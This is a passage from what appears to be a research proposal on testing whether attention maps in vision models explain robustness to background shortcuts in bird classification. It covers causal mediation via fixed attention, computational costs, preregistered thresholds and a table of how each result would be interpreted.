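Suppose accuracy is 90% on the usual background, 70% on a new one, and 74% on the new one with the attention weights from the usual one. Then 16 of the 20 lost percentage points arise without any change in attention. The third case would normally be unobservable, but a computer can run it, so no cross-world assumption is necessary. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies this approach to language models, holding a component fixed while the input changes.

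Some of the fixed attention may fall on the water, in which case CLS will still take in information from the land that replaces it. The researchers should therefore repeat the swap after moving nearly all CLS attention onto the bird. Any remaining change in the answers would then come mainly from background information that had leaked into the bird's patches or that CLS had gathered in unedited layers.

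### Costs and weak points

Occlusion would take a lot of computation. A 15×15 grid requires 225 passes per image, so 1,000 images and 250 models would require about 56 million passes. A well-equipped laboratory could manage the 200 training runs, but choosing the settings would require more. Every arm should get the same number of trials, and the validation data should have the same correlation as the training data, unlike in the main X-ray experiments of Viviano and colleagues.

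The training experiment also has only one starting model, so a clear result might not apply to CLIP or to a convolutional network. Repeating the correct and sham arms with a second model would take 80 more runs. Because the study uses pasted backgrounds, it would not test for shortcuts in the bird's texture or the brightness of the whole image.

Finally, the study needs a test set of blurred birds on their usual backgrounds, to measure how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the background.

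### What each result would mean

The researchers should publish their cut-offs before they start. Reasonable ones would be:

- **Overlap** is high if at least 75% of the CLS attention on patches lies inside the outline, and low if less than 50% does.
- **A model is robust** if it scores at least 90% on composites with backgrounds from the same class and loses less than 3 points with random ones. It is not robust if it loses more than 5.

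Models in between count neither for nor against sufficiency or necessity. In the training experiment, the smallest difference of interest is 2 points.

The study would provide strong evidence against the view that attention on the object helps if correct masks raised overlap by at least 0.10 but the confidence interval for their advantage over shuffled masks lay entirely below 2 points. Another form of guidance might still work, but defenders of the view would have to name one and test it.

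People who doubt that maps reveal anything about generalisation should change their minds if overlap predicts robustness at 0.3 or more after the controls, with both kinds of map. A gain from correct masks wouldn't be enough to refute them, because the masks might help for some reason other than increased overlap. The gain would be much stronger evidence if moving attention onto the bird in a frozen model also improved its answers and the control edit did not.

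The case for using context would be weaker if early masking and correct guidance did not reduce accuracy on blurred birds in their usual surroundings. This would suggest that the background does little to help the models, at least for this task.

| Result | Supports | Refutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial correlation of at least 0.3, with an interval above zero | Prediction | – |
| Interval for the partial correlation entirely below 0.3 | – | Prediction, at a useful strength |
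| Correct masks raise overlap and beat shuffled masks by 2 points or more with the planted correlation | Cause, if the gain passes through overlap | – |
| Correct masks raise overlap, but the interval for their advantage lies below 2 points | – | Cause, for this form of guidance |
| Correct and shuffled masks both beat plain fine-tuning by the same amount | – | Attention on the object as the explanation for that gain |
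| Moving attention onto the bird helps a frozen model, and moving it elsewhere does not | Cause | – |
| Moving attention onto the bird does not help a frozen model | – | Nothing by itself, since the edit may have damaged the model |
| A model with high overlap is not robust | – | Sufficiency |
| A model with low overlap is robust | – | Necessity |
| No exception of either kind among all the models | Sufficiency and necessity, for the models tested | – |
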